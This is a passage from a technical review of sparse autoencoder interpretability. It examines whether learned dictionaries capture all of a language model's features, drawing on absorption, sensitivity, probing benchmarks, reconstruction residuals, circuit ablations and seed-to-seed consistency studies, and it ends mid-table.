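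So the activation and the reconstruction both contained the information about the first letter, but the S latent alone does not show everywhere the model represents S. A check like the one Templeton and colleagues ran would probably miss this. For every letter, Chanin and colleagues found one or a few latents that clearly stood out as matching it, so a count of letters with a latent would have been 26 out of 26 or close to it. Yet no dictionary they tested could identify first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained on labelled activations.

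To measure absorption, they counted the tokens on which the probe was right, none of the letter's main latents was active, and a single other latent clearly represented the letter. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, several hundred including some for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger or sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases in which several latents represent the letter together or the main latent is weakly active.

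The measure relied on removing latents, so it worked only in early and middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version without that step, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Holes in a latent are more worrying for concepts that matter more than spelling. A deception latent with the same kind of hole could miss one type of deception while working well on every example a researcher happened to inspect.

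### How often latents fire when they should

First letters are easy to label, but most latents have no correct labels to check against. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without such labels. They took 15 texts on which a latent fired, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and measured the share on which the latent fired again. This share, the latent's sensitivity, estimates its recall for whatever concept the original texts seem to have in common.

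In Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94. With a million latents, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. In a separate, smaller-scale test, sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased for all seven types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to avoid this kind of problem.

Some latents with convincing labels did much worse than average. In one dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, but 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poorly written test texts do not seem to explain this. People who compared the texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from those examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated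 it.

These averages probably overstate how well the dictionaries do. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, as well as those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 51% of the latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. A latent at the frequency cutoff fires about once in 130,000 tokens, about 90 times as often as a concept with even odds of having a feature in the largest Claude dictionary. The test would also often miss small holes, because a latent that misses 1% of its instances would still fire on all 10 new texts about 90% of the time.

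Larger dictionaries therefore seem to improve one kind of recall and worsen another. They have latents for more of the concepts on a list, but on average each latent fires on a smaller share of the texts it should. Part of the loss may be harmless, because several latents can cover a concept together. In the Claude dictionaries, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Anyone looking for San Francisco would probably recognise all eleven. With absorption, however, the missing instances activate a latent like "short" instead, which someone looking for words that start with S would not think to check.

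### Detecting concepts from labelled examples

In 2025, three research teams tested how well sparse autoencoders detect concepts the researchers had chosen. The results were mostly negative. They are some evidence that dictionaries miss a lot, though weaker evidence than the scores suggest, and critics of the method often cite them for this point.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. For each task, they trained ordinary classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. They then selected the classifier that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected a latent-based classifier for 14 of the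 113 tasks, and including latent-based classifiers among the options slightly lowered average performance. They had expected the latents to help more when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no meaningful improvement in those cases either.

One task was to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, so a check in English alone would have counted "living room" as found. But when the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent's score fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

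That is direct evidence of low recall for one latent, but the overall comparison is harder to interpret. Ordinary classifiers could detect the concepts, so the information was in the activations, and the latent-based classifiers made less use of it. Some of it may have been in the residual, which no latent captures. It may also have been spread over more latents than the classifier used, and classifiers with more latents performed better. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing, so a complete dictionary could also have done worse than the ordinary classifiers in this comparison.

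Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 500 concepts, which is a larger number but says nothing about coverage. They sampled the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came from a latent that the dictionary already had. For each one, a language model wrote texts with and without the concept, and the team scored a dozen methods at telling them apart, on the same scale. Some of the average scores were:

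| Detection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Latent that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent that the label came from | 0.695 |

Most of the autoencoder's deficit disappears when the researchers use labelled examples to choose the latent instead of relying on the published label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels are part of the problem. A classifier that counts words scored almost as well as the best latent, even though it has no access to the model's activations and so can't have found any of the model's features. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a method has found a model's features, and a low score is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

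Wu and colleagues also tested steering, where sparse autoencoders did far worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering results by labelling latents with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, though prompting still did better. But their method kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so their results don't show how many tags had no good latent.

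Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes again did better than sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues recount that the team responded by giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

This is a good reason not to rely on latents to monitor prompts, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lacked one of the model's features. People defined the category "harmful intent" for a test, and the model may categorize prompts differently. Templeton and colleagues describe a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. It represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the current player or the opponent, although researchers had first assumed it would represent whether the piece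 was black or white. A dictionary with all of those features could still have failed a check for features that represent black and white pieces.

Peng and colleagues, like other defenders of sparse autoencoders, reply that beating a probe is a different test from finding concepts. One commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* agreed that the results matter little to people who only wanted autoencoders for unsupervised discovery, but still found them disappointing, having hoped that the method would be more broadly useful.

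The reply seems right about discovery claims, but it doesn't help a completeness claim. A dictionary that is supposed to contain everything should also contain the familiar concepts, in a form that lets people find them. We can't tell from the detection studies how many are missing, but they include particular failures, such as the French living rooms, that a defender of completeness would have to explain.

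### What a perfect score would establish

Suppose that some future dictionary passes a list check outright. Researchers draw *n* concepts at random from a reference set and find a latent for every one. If the dictionary actually lacks a share *p* of the set, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make the probability less than 5%. What remains is

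$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With *n* = 300, the missing share is below about 1%. Getting it below 0.1% takes 3,000 concepts.

That is a strong result for an afternoon's sampling, but it doesn't establish completeness. In a reference set of a million features, 1% is 10,000 features. Showing by sampling that nothing is missing takes almost as much work as checking the entire set. If exactly one feature is missing, a sample must cover 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of including it.

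The bound also assumes that the check never passes a concept that the dictionary lacks. If the check wrongly passes such concepts with probability *q*, the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). If a rater wrongly passes half of them, the bound after 300 successes is 2% missing instead of 1%. Some false matches are likely, because a language model writes the descriptions and every concept has five candidate latents.

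Random sampling is the most troublesome assumption. It requires every member of the reference set to have an equal chance of selection, which nobody can arrange for features that nobody has identified. Concepts are on a list because people noticed and named them, usually because they come up often. Templeton and colleagues' results show that frequency strongly affects whether a concept has a latent, so a list of familiar concepts will tend to make a dictionary look more complete than it is. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names, which was sensible for measuring frequency but excluded anything that takes a sentence to describe. Wu and colleagues sampled from a much larger and more varied collection, but it consisted of labels for latents already in the dictionary.

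To see how large the error could be, suppose a model has a million features and people have names for 100,000 of them. A dictionary has latents for all of the named features and 40% of the others. Researchers draw 300 of the named features at random, find every one in the dictionary, and correctly conclude that less than about 1% of the named features are missing. But the dictionary lacks 540,000 features, or 54% of the total, and the researchers could not discover this by drawing more names from the same list.

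## What a set of features leaves unexplained

Researchers can also test for completeness without a list of concepts, by measuring how much of the model's internal state or behaviour a set of features accounts for. They can rebuild the activations from a dictionary, predict the model's output from a few concepts, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit. If the set falls short, something is missing from it, but researchers can't tell from the shortfall how many features are missing or what they are.

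### Rebuilding the activations

The usual measure of reconstruction is variance explained. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, defines it as

$$\text{variance explained} = 1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation on token *i*, $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that returned the average activation for every token would score 0.

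Some errors in the activations may not matter to the model, so researchers also run the model on the reconstruction. They overwrite the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones, let the later layers finish the computation, and record how much the model's loss rises. (The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.) They often compare the rise with the damage from wiping out the layer's information altogether:

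$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{wiped}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{wiped}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

The share of loss recovered depends heavily on how the layer is removed for comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against setting the activations to zero. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Setting activations to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the loss were 2 normally and 12 with zeros, recovering 98.2% would still leave it at 2.18, and closing that remaining gap can take a lot of training.

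Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, given *n* latents in total and *k* active at a time:

$$e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}\;+\;e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

Only the left-hand term depends on *n*. With 128 active latents, the formula gives about 23% unexplained for 16 million latents and 18% for an unlimited number. Extrapolating that far is risky, but a constant term substantially improved the fit. The team had not expected one and suggested that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure.

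Against these figures, the 99.96% of variance explained in one recent dictionary looks close to complete. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained it on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, and show why the figure is misleading. Language models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, and as a result a single direction can account for nearly all of the variance. In this model it accounts for about 99.9%. The dictionary rebuilds that direction almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. If *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the dictionary makes no error along it, then

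$$\text{unexplained elsewhere}=\frac{\text{unexplained overall}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen, the correction multiplies the headline figure by about 890. Across the models Delisle and Tan measured, standard dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the error by about a third for Qwen but by less than 5% for the others. These dictionaries are small, with four latents per activation dimension, so larger ones would probably do better.

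The problem also affects dictionaries that other researchers rely on. Google released dictionaries of up to about a million latents for its Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction in these dictionaries was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. The effect was much smaller in some other public dictionaries, which normalise the activations.

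Measuring the model's loss avoids this distortion, but an unchanged loss doesn't prove the reconstruction is exact. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained dictionaries on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right. At some early layers, substituting the reconstruction lowered the loss.

### What the residual is made of

The residual may consist of features too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that there are very many of these in *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, an informal essay from July 2024. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets intersect. Olah assumed at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks per neighbourhood, and inferred that the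 model had at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million found by then. Claude could also identify Olah, though the dictionary had nothing close to a "Chris Olah" latent.

The comparison is to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but whose influence they can observe. Olah thought that the vast majority of features might be rare, and that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

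The estimate is very rough. It depends on one city being typical of everything Claude knows, and on Claude needing a separate feature for each coffee shop it knows about. The model might instead combine broader features, as with the missing London boroughs. The argument is better evidence that the dictionary was far from covering what Claude knew than it is for any particular total.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual directly. They use "dark matter" for all of the unexplained variance, whether or not it comes from rare features. There is a simple way to see what missing features should look like. If the feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, the strength of each feature is roughly the activation's component along its direction. A residual made of missing features would then be

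$$x-\hat{x}\;\approx\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} z_i a_i\;\approx\;\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\,x$$

The expression in brackets is a fixed matrix, so one linear map should predict the residual from the activation. Errors from other sources need not follow this pattern.

The team tested 329 public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted the best linear map from activation to residual on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted about half of the residual, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

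When dictionaries grew but the number of active latents stayed the same, the linearly predictable part of the residual shrank. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell a little in some others. If the middle-layer trend continues, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error there, which would help explain the constant term that Gao and colleagues needed.

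To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each, using a dictionary for which the parts were about equal in size. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The nonlinear part still matters to the model's performance, since restoring either part to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

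The nonlinear part may still come from the autoencoder rather than from something in the model that the autoencoder missed. The autoencoder's reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear part's variance, although Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly true by construction. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more powerful procedure reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part, and most of it remains unidentified.

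### Common features that use up latents

Adding latents may also fail to find rare features because training uses the extra latents on other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen. Some features may need several dimensions instead of a single direction. Days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. An autoencoder can reconstruct points on a circle with a few latents, but it can lower its loss further by using many, each covering a short arc.

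The model treats training as a problem of dividing up *N* latents. Feature *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, after which its remaining loss is $L_i(n_i)$. Training chooses the division that minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

If each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough to represent it, and the next latent is always best used for a new feature. But if a common feature lies on a circle, a 50th latent for that circle may reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

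To see how bad this could get, Michaud and colleagues assume that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as dictionary size to the power 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature had a loss that kept falling as more latents were assigned to it, and every other feature needed just one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, with the other 97 million latents going to the most common one.

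Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, because they don't know how the frequencies of real features fall off or what shapes those features have. Their experiments give some reason for doubt. When the artificial data lay on a hollow sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss kept falling with more latents. When the strength of the feature also varied, which is probably more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, because thousands of latents sharing one small feature should point in almost the same direction. Few latents did, and in the dictionary the researchers examined more closely, each of those had a nearest neighbour that never fired.

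A falling reconstruction error does not by itself show that additional latents represent new features, because the error also falls when they subdivide old ones.

### How many rare features fit in a small residual

Suppose that a feature is active on one token in 10 million, and that its contribution there is as large as the whole activation. A dictionary without this feature gets that token completely wrong. Averaged over all tokens, however, the mistake adds only about one ten-millionth to the unexplained share of the variance. If the dictionary explains 99.9% of the variance, the remaining 0.1% has room for

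$$\frac{0.001}{0.0000001}=10{,}000$$

such features.

Most features are weaker than that, because each activation is a sum of many. If a missing feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, and its squared size there is *s* times the average variance per token, it adds about *ps* to the unexplained share, provided that the errors from different features add up. The 0.1% could then contain a million missing features with *s* = 0.01 and the same frequency. A residual of 12%, the lowest in Delisle and Tan's range, could contain 120 million. These are upper limits, and the residual may contain far fewer features or none.

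The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, so that frequency isn't an extreme choice.

A feature this rare may not appear in the test text at all. Delisle and Tan took their activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. If occurrences are independent, a feature that occurs on one token in 10 million has about a 61% chance of never appearing in that much text. For the 247,000 activations in Engels and colleagues, the chance is about 98%. A feature that never appears adds nothing to the measured residual, however important it is when it does appear. Using the model's loss doesn't help much, since it is also an average. If lacking the feature raised the loss by 10, a huge error, on the one token in 10 million where it occurs, the average loss would rise by 0.000001.

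Reporting the worst errors alongside the average would help reveal strong features missing from the dictionary, since a token that the dictionary gets completely wrong would stand out. This would work only if the feature appeared in the text being tested, and weak features would still be hard to spot.

The residual is still useful, because a large one is enough to refute a claim of completeness. If "all" means everything needed to rebuild the activations, a dictionary that leaves 12% of the variance unexplained is incomplete, and critics can show this without naming a missing feature.

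In the GPT-4 experiment, the model performed substantially worse without the residual. If the dictionary had every feature and the residual were only noise, the model should have worked about as well without it. Some of the loss may come from errors that the autoencoder introduces, so it doesn't measure how much is missing, but anyone who claims the dictionary is complete has to account for it.

### Predicting a classifier's decisions

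One can require a set of features to capture only as much information as the model needs to reach its decision, rather than to account for the activations. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define a completeness score for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

They cut the classifier in two at one of its layers. For each input, they measure how far the activations at that layer point along each concept's direction, setting low values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these concept scores back into activations, which they feed into the second half of the classifier. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the original:

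$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

The score can reveal a gap that someone judging concepts one at a time could easily miss. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are on, where each is on with probability one half. Someone who knows every input except one can't do better than guessing, so that set of concepts scores 0. Adding the last input raises the score to 1.

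They also tested a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy if guessing gives 50%. Two of the concepts captured negative language, such as "wasting my time", and the other two mostly captured positive language.

This is strong evidence that the four concepts contain nearly all the information needed for the classifier's decision, but not that the classifier represents only those four. For example, it might also distinguish horror films from comedies, but a concept for that wouldn't raise the score if the decision doesn't depend on it. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so four concepts that predict one yes-or-no decision would be a tiny part of what it represents.

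A high score also doesn't show that the concepts mean anything to people. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, principal components maximise a version of the score that uses squared error in place of accuracy. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and the first *m* of them rebuild the activations with the smallest squared error of any *m* directions. If the second half of the classifier preserves distances, they also give the smallest squared error in its output. If the original output also matches the correct labels exactly, they give the smallest squared error in predicting the labels.

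Yeh and colleagues call these conditions "extremely stringent", and real classifiers generally won't meet them, but the concern doesn't depend on the proof. Principal components are chosen to minimize the error in rebuilding the activations, regardless of whether they mean anything to people, and the full set rebuilds the activations perfectly. In a test with artificial images, people looked at examples for five directions at a time and tried to identify the five shapes that mattered. They found all five from the concepts that Yeh and colleagues' method had learned, but an average of 3.9 from principal components. One component's examples all contained two different shapes. The learned concepts did better partly because the method's objective included an extra term that rewarded coherent examples, so their interpretability didn't come from the completeness score alone.

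### Removing everything outside a circuit

A set of concepts can predict a model's decision even if the model reaches it in another way. Ablation tests check for this by removing parts of the model and observing what it does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Attention heads move information between tokens. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team proposed a circuit of 26 heads that find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one.

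To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about who is giving the drink to whom but keeps the grammar. They measured performance, *F*, as the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The whole model scored 3.56, and the circuit alone scored 0.46 less, or 87% as much. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's.

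A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two separate circuits for a task and needs only one of them to succeed. A researcher who finds one will see perfect performance when everything else is gone. Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness more strictly. For every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, removing *K* should affect the circuit and the whole model *M* in the same way, which means that

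$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small. In the example, taking *K* to be the whole of the known circuit exposes the gap, since nothing is left of the circuit but the model still succeeds.

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When the team removed the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

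A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. The team tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and the gaps were small. They then searched for large gaps by building up *K* one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap they found was 3.09, which is 87% of the whole model's original performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had larger gaps on the easier tests but about the same gap on this one.

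So the circuit fails the strictest version of the test, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If they had stopped after the random subsets, their incomplete circuit would have looked good. Even if the circuit had passed, the test would have covered only attention heads, because they left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, in place throughout, and the model can't do the task without them.

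*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied ablation tests to larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The task was to label sentences with invented words after seeing a few examples. In Qwen3-4B, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, the amount by which it favours the right label over the wrong one. Expanding the set to 189 heads raised the margin to more than twice that of the intact model.

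Gao and Gao describe the larger circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That seems too generous by Wang and colleagues' standard, under which a circuit should match the model, so one that does much better than the model also fails to match it. The larger circuit does better because it leaves out heads that, on balance, push against the right answer, but those heads are part of how the model behaves. Gao and Gao checked that their groups of heads had similar effects on new prompts, but they did not report searching for subsets that would expose missing parts.

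The result also depended on what replaced the removed heads' output. The named heads did far better than random ones when the replacements were outputs from prompts with the same pair of labels, but no better than random ones, or none at all, when the replacements were averages from ordinary text. Those averages were so unlike the values the later layers normally receive that the test could not be used to distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. A poor score in such a test can therefore mean that the replacement broke the model, not that the circuit is incomplete.

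## Repeating the search with other seeds, sizes and data

A researcher can also test a completeness claim by running the same method again. If the features form a definite set and the method finds all of them, every run must return them all. When two lists differ, at least one has left out a real feature or included something that isn't one. Anything that appears on only one list may be a feature the other run missed, so researchers have specific candidates to examine rather than just the size of a shortfall.

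Sparse autoencoders are easy to test this way. Their training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Two runs can use the same model, text and settings and differ only in the seed.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had about 33,000 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so the researchers needed a rule for pairing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. The similarity of two directions *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

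$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most pairs of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents passed, and 30% did for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary.

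A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a fairly lenient cutoff. The exact value probably doesn't matter much, because the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs.

Some of the unshared latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. Its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A good label is weak evidence of a real feature, as Heap and colleagues showed with random transformers, and shared latents had better labels on average. Still, it would be surprising if every well-labelled latent found by only one run were an accident.

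The shared fraction varies widely between settings. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same threshold to decoder directions alone and reported fractions from 9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 71% for Pythia 1.4B. The fraction also varied with the training text. For Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% when the autoencoders trained on text the model had written, and 13% when they trained on a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data.

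Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more hopeful. With a well-chosen autoencoder, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents on a language model's activations. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely, partly because labels could then carry over from one run to the next. But an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that the runs shared 80% of their latents. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the others had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the latents would fail Paulo and Belrose's test.

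### Larger dictionaries

Changing the size of a dictionary can also change what its latents represent. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Splitting alone would not show that the small dictionary had missed anything, since it arguably covered the same features more coarsely.

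Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They call a latent novel if it lowers the error, because it adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. A rise in error means that the latent overlaps with one already there, so the combined dictionary adds the same information twice. In the pair of dictionaries they examined most closely, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, so they used that cutoff to separate the two groups.

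The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in the smallest. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, according to the review version of the paper. The larger dictionary's own error was about 18% lower, so roughly half of its advantage came from information that the smaller one had missed. Leask and colleagues found novel latents at each of the four increases in dictionary size, up to 12,288 latents. The drop in error is better evidence of incompleteness than a low shared fraction, because a meaningless latent would be unlikely to reduce the error.

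Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per coloured shape, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The nine latents contain no more information than the six, but someone counting latents would conclude that the model had nine features.

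Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, instead of on activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

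Leask and colleagues conclude that latents are often not atomic, meaning they can be divided further. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest might include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiment is good evidence that narrow latents overlap with broader ones, but weaker evidence that the narrow ones are only combinations.

Many latents also recur when the dictionary size or training data changes. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size they trained, and that dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

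### Which latents come back

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent recurred once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent recurs. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if any latent in that run had a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% recurred in at most 5%, and 38% were in between.

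The latents that almost never recurred fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their labels more often described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", and less often phrases or meanings. They also mattered less individually, since removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

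When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still score well, but the share of latents that recurred fell sharply. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a good label score that a latent reflects something the model learned.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they could get much of the same information from one. They trained three runs of Pythia 70M autoencoders at each of three sparsity settings. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were, and 3% when 256 were. At the sparsest setting, a classifier using six measurements from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Latents with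 close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

More training data helps make latents reproducible, but an autoencoder's performance is a poor guide to whether they are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B, with a standard autoencoder and a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens.

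| Training tokens | Shared with reference, standard | Shared with reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
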